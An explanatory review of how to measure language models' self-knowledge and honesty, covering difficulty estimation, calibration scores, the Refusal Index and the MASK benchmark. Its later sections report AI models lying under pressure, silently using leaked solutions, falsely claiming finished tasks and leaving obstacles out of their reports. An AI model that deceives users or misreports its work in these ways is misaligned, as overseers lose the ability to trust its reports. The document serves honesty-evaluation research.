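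With enough models, even a simple estimate of difficulty can work. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses the natural logarithm of (1 − average score) / average score. An item that models get right 20% of the time has a difficulty of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. The resulting difficulty ranking also held for the Qwen3 models, which were not used to estimate it. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated weakly or not at all with this ranking. To hold difficulty constant for language models, we therefore need to estimate it from language models' answers.

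### When the item response assumptions fail

A small set of models gives poor estimates of difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu found that the error falls with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again makes its results more precise but doesn't increase the number of distinct models.

Related models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two versions of Llama gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.9%. If most of the models used to estimate difficulty come from one family, the questions that family tends to miss will look hard for all models. We would then underestimate an unrelated model's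 chance of answering those questions correctly, and its justified answers would look reckless. Leaving the tested model and its close relatives out of the difficulty estimates keeps its own failures from affecting which questions count as hard.

Item response models don't fit every item. They assume that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that several questions about the same case break this assumption, and recommends treating them as a single unit. Other items hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. In the MMLU analysis, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated slope of zero, so we can't estimate their difficulty from the data.

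Balkır and colleagues drop the few items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a similar pattern to find faulty questions. In data from 114 models on seven benchmarks, 81% of the items its method flagged had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the others. Someone should still check flagged items before dropping them, because some could be sound questions that mislead the better models, and those are some of the best tests of self-knowledge.

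A single ability score may also be too simple. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering some law questions correctly and a 20% chance on some medical ones, but the Rasch model estimates a 50% chance for all of them. If the model answers the law questions and abstains on the medical ones, its abstentions will look unrelated to its estimated chance, even though it judged well which questions it was likely to get right. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of this problem in some subjects. One common factor explained 64% of the variation between models in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. We can test for the problem by comparing the predicted chances with forced-answer results on a sample of questions.

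Simulations can't settle how much these problems matter if they generate their data from the same formulas. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) favours item response models over simple averages when models answer different items. For its tests outside language, it simulated its data this way, and it says the result still needs to be confirmed on real data.

### Latent Confidence Alignment Error

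Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, apply item response theory to stated confidence. Their score, the Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE), compares the chance of error that a model states with the chance of error that the Rasch model predicts:

LCAE = −(1/Q) × Σ [e × log(c) + (1 − e) × log(1 − c)]

Q is the number of items, e is the Rasch model's estimate of the tested model's chance of error on an item, and c is the chance of error that the tested model states for that item. Statisticians call this formula cross-entropy. Lower scores are meant to be better.

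Chen and colleagues gave 20 models 100 text questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test. Each model answered under five different prompts, and they treated the 100 combinations of model and prompt as separate test-takers. They then showed each model the question and its own answer under the standard prompt, and asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. In some conditions the model could also reflect on its answer step by step, or saw a difficulty signal, the average chance of error for all the models on that item.

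| Model | Ability | LCAE, no help | LCAE with reflection | LCAE with difficulty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.45 | 4.13 | 5.87 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.02 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.67 |

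Across all 20 models, the difficulty signal lowered LCAE by 0.67, while reflection alone had no significant effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that models of similar ability can differ greatly in self-assessment, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do here.

The improvement from the difficulty signal isn't good evidence of better self-knowledge. The signal comes from the same Rasch estimates as the target, so a model could move closer to the target just by repeating the number it was shown. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the signal from the models under test may introduce bias.

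LCAE also penalises a model for knowing which of its answers are right. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of error on every item, and a model gets half of them right. If it states a 1% chance of error on each right answer and 99% on each wrong one, its self-knowledge is nearly perfect, but its LCAE is 2.31. A model that always states 50% gets a better LCAE of 0.69, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If we replace e with the actual outcome, 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, the first model scores 0.01 and the second still scores 0.69.

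This problem could be serious in the medical experiment, because the models judged a particular answer they could see. A program that always stated a 50% chance of error would have scored 0.69, better than every model in the table in every condition. The models may have been badly overconfident, or some may have used information about particular answers that the Rasch model couldn't predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 4.13 is possible only if it often stated chances very close to 0% or 100%, but LCAE doesn't measure how often it was right when it did.

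The lowest possible LCAE also depends on difficulty. For a given e, the score is lowest when c equals e, but that minimum isn't zero. It is the entropy of e, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is:

minimum = −e × log(e) − (1 − e) × log(1 − e)

The minimum is 0.69 when the chance of error is 50%, 0.33 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.06 when it is 1% or 99%. Two models could each state their chances of error perfectly and still differ by 0.37 because one had a 50% chance of error on each question and the other had a 10% chance. That is more than the 0.10 gap between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B without help. A difference in the minimum can't explain the 3.07 gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the minimum is never above 0.69.

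Subtracting the entropy from each item's score gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has the same minimum for every item: it is zero whenever the stated and predicted chances agree. It still penalises a model for using information about its own answers that the Rasch model lacks.

To measure a model's knowledge of particular answers, we have to compare its confidence with its actual results among items of similar difficulty. For example, we can measure overconfidence and AUROC on only the items where the model's estimated chance of success is between 40% and 60%. Nelson and colleagues did much the same when they paired forgotten answers of roughly equal difficulty. Each group needs to cover a narrow range of difficulty, because any remaining differences can look like knowledge of particular answers.

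## Scores meant to separate self-knowledge from ability

Researchers have proposed several scores that summarize a model's self-knowledge in one number and are meant to be unaffected by its ability. Some remove much of the effect of ability, but all tend to rise when a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones, even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same.

### AUROC and mixed difficulty

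AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It requires no assumptions about how confidence is distributed, but the score depends heavily on which questions are asked.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, all correctly, and 100 hard ones, each with a 50% chance of being right. It gets 50 of the hard ones right. It states 90% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as one half. All the wrong answers are to hard questions, so the right answer has higher confidence when it comes from an easy question, which happens two thirds of the time. Otherwise the two are tied. AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.83.

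Suppose the same model takes a test of 200 medium questions, has a 75% chance of answering each one correctly, and states the same confidence every time. It again gets 150 right, but its AUROC is 0.5. In both tests, the model can't tell which of two equally hard questions it got wrong. Its AUROC is higher on the first test only because it can tell easy questions from hard ones.

Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, use a similar extreme case and show a milder version of the effect in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Software adjusted the contrast throughout so that everyone got about 71% right. They scored each participant's confidence first on the contrast level that participant saw most often, then on all levels together. Performance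 was about the same both times, but AUROC was 0.034 higher with all levels included. The increase was larger for participants who had seen more varied contrasts.

Benchmark questions vary far more in difficulty than the questions in this experiment did. On a test with only trivial and impossible questions, almost any model would have a high AUROC, which would hide differences in self-knowledge.

### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

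AUROC also depends on ability when a task has two possible answers, even if all the questions are equally hard. In 2012, the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a correction for this based on signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from noisy evidence.

Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review gives the model some amount of evidence on a scale from negative to positive. The evidence from positive reviews follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the evidence from negative reviews. The distance between the centres of the two curves, called d' ("d-prime"), measures how well the model does the task:

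d' = z(share of positive reviews called positive) − z(share of negative reviews called positive)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that labels 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative reviews as positive has a d' of about 2.

The model should be more confident when the evidence is further from the dividing line between the two answers. An ideal observer bases its confidence on exactly the evidence it used for its answer. If it also favours neither answer, d' fully determines its AUROC:

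| d' | Right answers | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d' reverses this calculation. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. If a model has a d' of 2, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal observer's would with a d' of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5. A weaker model with a d' of 1 and the same AUROC, 0.66, has an M-ratio of 1, because its confidence uses all the evidence it has. In practice, software fits meta-d' to the full set of confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant across the task.

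### How well the M-ratio works in people

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 scores on data from two-choice tasks. He measured how much each score changed between hard and easy versions of the same task, on the reasoning that a person's self-knowledge shouldn't depend on which version they happen to get. This table gives the change for six of the scores, in standard deviations averaged over three datasets:

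| Score | Change from hard to easy |
|---|---|
| Gamma, the usual score in memory experiments | +2.95 |
| Meta-d' | +2.47 |
| AUROC | +2.29 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 |
| AUROC divided by an ideal observer's AUROC | −0.39 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 |

The M-ratio removes most of the dependence on performance but overcorrects slightly, so people look a little worse on easy tasks. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, also found that the M-ratio, typically 0.8, fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d' across a large collection of confidence experiments. He measured d' and the M-ratio on separate halves of each person's data, so random error shared by the two measures can't explain the link. In his simulations, adding random error to confidence was enough to make the M-ratio depend on performance, most strongly near chance, where the ratio dropped towards zero.

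The ratio is also noisy. Even among people who had answered at least 400 questions, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev found that people's M-ratios agreed poorly when they repeated a task on different days, with a reliability of 0.42 at 400 questions a day, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The M-ratio doesn't solve the problem of mixed difficulty either. In Rahnev and Fleming's data, it was 0.18 higher when they included all contrast levels, although d' hardly changed. They recommend using a single difficulty level or, if that isn't possible, scoring each level separately and averaging the results.

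### Two-choice tasks and open-ended questions

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that AI researchers should use meta-d' wherever they can. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences in each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

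M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely followed d' across the nine combinations of model and task, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but its M-ratio didn't, so the AUROC differences probably reflect how well it did each task. DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

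This is good evidence that AUROC can mislead when performance differs. But the M-ratios may be too high, because some sentences are surely easier to judge than others, and mixed difficulty inflates the ratio. The inflation could also differ between the three tasks.

Open-ended questions cause a more basic problem because they have no d' in the sense above. A model asked who won a prize, for example, doesn't choose between two answers. Some researchers instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item and confidence as the model's response. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio is therefore close to 1 by construction, however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. The remaining variation mostly reflects whether confidence is more spread out among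 right answers or among wrong ones.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio in this way, and so did *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026). The latter study ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four topics, to 1.54, the highest, while the order of the topics by AUROC didn't change. Every d' was below 0.9, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error in them.

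Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d' for two-choice tasks and accept that its assumptions may fail elsewhere, while Cacioli rejects it for open-ended questions. Both appear to be right. The M-ratio is a reasonable choice for true-or-false questions of similar difficulty, but it can't be used to compare models on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

### An information measure and a corrected finding

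Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a score that doesn't require a two-way choice. It measures how much of our uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the model's confidence:

score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The score is I / H, where H is the entropy of right and wrong answers and I is the average reduction in that entropy from knowing the model's confidence. When a model gets 75% right, H is 0.81 bits. In the earlier test of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, knowing the confidence leaves no uncertainty about the easy questions and one bit about each hard one, an average of 0.5 bits. The score is (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.81, or 0.38. On the 200 medium questions, where confidence is always the same, the score is 0. Dividing by H adjusts for overall accuracy, but the mix of difficulties still changes the score.

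Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, taking the average log-probability of the words in an answer as its confidence. These are the TriviaQA results:

| Model | Accuracy | Information score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
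| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The previous version of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, and that ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by informativeness. That result came largely from a faulty grading program, which often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its information score from 0.33, the highest of the four, to 0.21.

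The rank correlation between accuracy and the information score weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. With only four models, chance would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. Cacioli no longer claims that more accurate models monitor themselves less well. The corrected grader still makes some errors. People judged 18% of the answers it rejected to be right, and this share differs between models.

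The new score ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both datasets, so it hasn't yet led to a different conclusion. Cacioli argues for it on the grounds that it predicts how much a model gains from abstaining. If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, accuracy rises by 26 points for base Llama, 24 for Llama Instruct and 17 for Gemma. Across all four models, the gains follow the order of the information scores.

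But a more accurate model also has less room to improve. Gemma could gain at most 37 points before reaching 100%, while base Llama could gain 48 if all its right answers were in the half it kept. Base Llama achieved 55% of its possible gain, Llama Instruct 59% and Gemma 47%. Gemma still ranks last, but Llama Instruct now ranks above base Llama.

### The Refusal Index

The scores so far all need a confidence value for each answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which uses only abstentions and right or wrong answers. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting the question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

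To estimate the index, Pan and colleagues run the test once with abstention allowed, then ask the skipped questions again and require an answer. The weaker model in the earlier worked example abstains on 695 of 1,000 items. On average, it would get 138.5 of the other 305 wrong in the first run and 561.5 of the skipped 695 wrong in the second, for an overall error rate of 70%. If its abstentions were unrelated to its errors, it would get only about 487 of the 695 wrong.

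The method then assumes that every question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to be wrong. Together the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and the model abstains or errs whenever the relevant score passes a cutoff. A correlation of 0.55 between the hidden scores reproduces the 561.5 errors. A standard formula converts this into a rank correlation:

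Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(0.55 / 2) = 0.53

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA. They also tested some of the models on PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, and on three datasets that supply misleading, contradictory or incomplete passages. On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The main evidence for the index is that it stays stable when a model becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. The index typically varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 19% for attempted accuracy and 22% for the F-score. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, at 23%. A developer therefore can't improve a model's index much just by telling it to abstain more.

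The evidence that the index is independent of ability is weaker. Accuracy explained about 24% of the differences in the index between models, but with only 16 models, the real link could be absent or fairly strong. The order of the models also changed a good deal between tests. Agreement across eight settings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. However, once Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index ranked models more consistently than any other score.

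They also found that the bell-curve assumption fitted their data better on average than three alternatives. We can't learn much from this comparison, because once we know how often a model abstains and how often it is wrong, one more number fixes the whole table of outcomes, so some correlation will always fit exactly. The stability across prompts is better evidence for the assumption.

### What a narrow range of difficulty does

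Pan and colleagues changed the prompts but didn't vary the difficulty mix on its own. We can calculate the expected effect of varying it using the policy from the earlier worked example, in which a model answers 10%, 50% and 95% of the time when its chance of success is 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. For AUROC and the information score, we assume the model's confidence always equals its chance of success.

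| Items at 10% / 50% / 90% | AUROC | Information score | Refusal Index | Failure-conditioned error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 300 / 100 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 17% |
| 100 / 300 / 600 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 350 / 300 / 350 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 100 / 800 / 100 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 31% |

The first two rows are the weaker and stronger models from that example. The three scores are nearly the same for both, as they should be, while the failure-conditioned error rate doubles, so the newer scores are clearly better in this case.

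In the last row, most items have a 50% chance of success, and all three scores fall sharply although the policy is the same. By definition, the Refusal Index should be 1 in every row, because the model always abstains more often when its chance of success is lower. But the index is estimated from individual right and wrong answers, and the model's abstentions can't predict whether it will get a 50% item right, because that depends on luck. The more such items a test contains, the lower the estimate. Estimates for the same policy range from 0.20 to 0.66, a wider range than Pan and colleagues found among 16 real models on SimpleQA. Real tests probably differ from each other less than these invented ones do.

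Their results offer weak evidence of this effect. All five models with published figures for both tests had a higher index on PreciseWikiQA than on SimpleQA, with averages of 0.48 and 0.37. SimpleQA's filter removed questions that were easy for OpenAI's models, which may have narrowed its range of difficulty, but the tests also differ in other ways.

Standardising the difficulty mix, as with the failure-conditioned error rate, would make any of these scores fairer to compare, but it wouldn't show whether a model's confidence identifies which particular answers are wrong. In the table's example, AUROC among items with the same chance of success would be 0.5 at every level, because the model's confidence matches that chance exactly but contains no further information about any single answer.

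## Comparing honesty across generations of models

Even a perfect measure of self-knowledge wouldn't show whether a model is honest. A wrong answer may be a reasonable attempt that turned out false, a guess made despite an instruction to abstain, or a statement that contradicts what the model itself gives as the truth. The failure-conditioned error rate counts all three alike, so a change from one model to the next doesn't show which kind has become more common.

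### Three kinds of wrong answer

Suppose someone injured in an accident asks a friend how long they have to file a claim, and the friend says a year. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *I-CALM* to argue that whether the friend did anything wrong depends on the basis for the answer. A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, but one who has only watched lawyer shows should have said "I don't know". We can add a third friend who knows that the limit is two years but says one year anyway, and a grader would mark all three answers wrong.

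Three invented models with 100 failures each show what the rate leaves out:

| Replies that were not correct | Careful model | Bluffing model | Lying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable answers that were false | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Guesses despite an instruction to abstain | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Statements the model represents as false | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Failure-conditioned error rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

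We can tell the careful model from the bluffing one only if we know each model's chance of success and the threshold it was supposed to use. Identifying the lying model requires knowing how it answers when it has no incentive to lie.

People disagree about whether a model is being dishonest when it guesses. *Worth Reading* (2026) summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that such answers are "shameless guesses", because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Some readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false account that the speaker believes, while others call the answers lies.

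Developers' definitions differ too. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it. According to the summary, Anthropic defines honesty as asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. Under that definition, a confident guess is dishonest even if the model has no belief that contradicts it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A test that detects only lies would miss these guesses.

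### What MASK found about lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests only for lying. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. By this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two indirect questions added if the question has a yes-or-no answer. Another language model identifies the answer in each reply, and software compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral ones. The example counts as a lie if they conflict, but not if the model dodged the question under pressure or gave inconsistent neutral answers.

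Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 between compute and accuracy and −0.60 between compute and honesty.

Ability also affects this score. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie by their definition. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the examples where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief on half of the examples and the larger one on 90%, they lie on 20% and 36% of all examples, respectively. Some of the negative correlation could come from this difference. In a separate analysis of how much models value honesty, Ren and colleagues leave out examples without a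 consistent belief, and this is also the fairer way to compare generations.

The labels seem fairly reliable. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role that had created the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the labels in 84% of cases.

It is less clear how well lying on MASK predicts lying in ordinary use. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story, and others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. A low score therefore partly reflects willingness to follow bad instructions. Plain factual questions apply no such pressure, so we can't use MASK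 to work out how many of the wrong answers on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience are lies.

A later result shows that newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a lower MASK honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it toward such claims. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged the request to be low-harm. This reasoning is direct evidence of the third kind of wrong answer, and a failure-conditioned error rate can't provide that evidence.

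### From a higher rate to "less honest"

When Claude Fable 5 came out, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and 15th for its non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The non-hallucination rate is one minus the failure-conditioned error rate, so a reader could easily conclude that Fable 5 was less honest than many weaker models. The same conclusion is tempting when the rate rises from one version of a model to the next. It depends on four premises:

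| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The rate rose by more than chance, on the same questions with the same prompt and grader | The number of failures, and a fresh run of the old model |
| The new model's failures were not nearer misses than the old model's | Forced-answer runs of both models |
| The new model answered below the confidence at which it should have abstained | A stated threshold, and estimates of its chance of success |
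| Answering below that confidence is dishonest | A definition of honesty |

The first three premises need evidence, and a leaderboard usually provides only part of the evidence for the first. The second is the most likely to fail as ability rises, since a model with perfect self-knowledge can have a higher rate just because it is more able. The third is hard to check when the prompt only tells the model to answer if it is confident. The last premise depends on the choice of definition. Anthropic's definition supports it, but MASK's doesn't.

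A fall in the rate is no easier to interpret, since the developer may just have made the new model more cautious.

Getting more answers right doesn't show that a model has become more honest, though developers are more likely to infer this than the opposite. If two models answer every question and the new one gets 80% right instead of 60%, its attempted accuracy is 20 points higher even though neither model ever admitted ignorance.

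To conclude from higher attempted accuracy that a new model is more honest, we would need to show that the improvement is larger than the model's extra knowledge explains, and that it comes from withholding answers that would have been wrong. A forced-answer run can test both. We would also need a test like MASK to show that the model says what it believes. Without that evidence, a rise in attempted accuracy shows only that the model's answers are more reliable, which is useful but isn't the same as honesty.

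### What system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 card reports the net score on the public questions of AA-Omniscience and splits the replies into correct, incorrect and abstained, so readers can calculate any of the other scores for factual honesty. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57, slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

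The net score hardly changed, so right answers must have increased by about as much as wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same facts, Mythos 5.1 had about a 50% chance of being right on the questions it newly attempted, which is the net score's threshold for answering. The extra wrong answers may therefore reflect a small change in how confident the model must be before it answers, which is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than its result on MASK.

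The factual section has no forced-answer run and doesn't adjust for ability. Another test in the same card does account for ability. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution had leaked into the files, and checked whether they told the user where the answer came from. A more capable model may find the leaked solution more often, which gives it more chances to hide the source. Anthropic reports how often each model silently used a leaked answer, both across all tasks and once it had found one. Mythos 5.1 silently used the answer 70% of the time, more than Mythos 5, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

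A summary can hide how much these measures disagree. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK, about the same on the factual net score, and better in an automated audit, where it less often falsely claimed to have finished tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Readers can interpret such a claim only if they know which score improved and whether the model's knowledge did too.

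OpenAI tests whether a model admits that something stopped it from doing its work, which is a different part of honesty. According to the company's summary of its November card, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Unlike an error rate on trivia, this result doesn't depend directly on how many facts a model has learned.

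### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposes telling the model, with each question, how confident it should be before answering and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The suggested confidence thresholds include 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the middle penalty, but its formula gives 3.) It recommends adding these instructions to widely used benchmarks, since nine of the ten reviewed in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance.

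With several levels, researchers can check whether a model's answers change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and suggest testing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. It also offers a way round the problem of ability, because we can look only at the answers a model gives at one level and withdraws at the next. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions at two levels:

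| Stated threshold | Stronger model: right / wrong / abstained | Weaker model: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 / 100 / 100 | 300 / 100 / 600 |
| 75% | 740 / 60 / 200 | 180 / 20 / 800 |
| Answers withdrawn | 60 right, 40 wrong | 120 right, 80 wrong |

At the 50% level, the failure-conditioned error rate is 50% for the stronger model and 14% for the weaker one. But for both models, 60% of the withdrawn answers would have been right. A model that follows the instructions should withdraw answers whose chance of being right is between 50% and 75%, so both models meet this standard. An overconfident model would withdraw answers that were right less than half the time. The comparison of withdrawn answers uses only answers near the threshold, where a model's policy is clearest.

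Models interpret an instruction to abstain when uncertain very differently if it doesn't give a confidence threshold. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, on a set of questions about obscure facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. The researchers then announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for the models' confidence and included some principles about truthfulness. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got about 64% of those right, so it answered too readily.

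Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that stating a penalty can't make a model know its own chances of being right. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested them at 65% and 85%, so that the models couldn't succeed by memorizing how to behave at the training thresholds. The training brought no consistent gain. A separate program that learned to filter the original model's answers did better on trivia questions like those it had learned from, but on a second set of questions it scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

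Models may also ignore the number, as those in Moon's experiments did once the prompt restricted the form of their replies. The design tests how a model handles uncertainty, so a model could follow every threshold perfectly and still lie when someone gives it a reason to. Most users also never state a penalty.

### Keeping anchor items

Changing a benchmark's questions between versions can make a model look more or less honest than its predecessor. The usual remedy in educational testing is to keep some questions, called anchor items, in every version. If the same model, with the same prompt and settings, has a failure-conditioned error rate of 50% on the old questions and 58% on the new ones, the 8-point difference comes from the questions or from chance. We shouldn't attribute a similar difference between two models to honesty unless it also appears on the anchor items.

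Evaluators have to rerun old models on the anchor items whenever the prompt, the grader or the settings change. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It also corrected the model's results on a medical benchmark because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. The difference between an old published score and a new one could partly reflect changes like these.

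An anchor item can be harder for one model than for another, so the comparison still needs a common difficulty mix. Anchor items can also leak into training data. Anthropic used the public questions from AA-Omniscience to test a model whose knowledge runs to June 2026, and some of them may have been in its training data. Once questions leak, models answer them correctly, so they drop out of the failures, and the remaining failures may no longer resemble the original set. Keeping the items secret helps, but a developer must still run its models on them, and old models eventually become unavailable.

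### Planting tasks that no model can do

If every model fails a task, differences in ability can't change which failures we compare. For example, a tester might ask models to summarize a report that isn't in the folder. No model can do this, so the test measures only whether each one says the file is missing.

OpenAI runs tests of this type. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. These results are better evidence of a decline in candour than a higher error rate on factual questions would be, but the effect of the extra instructions shows that the behaviour depends on the setting.

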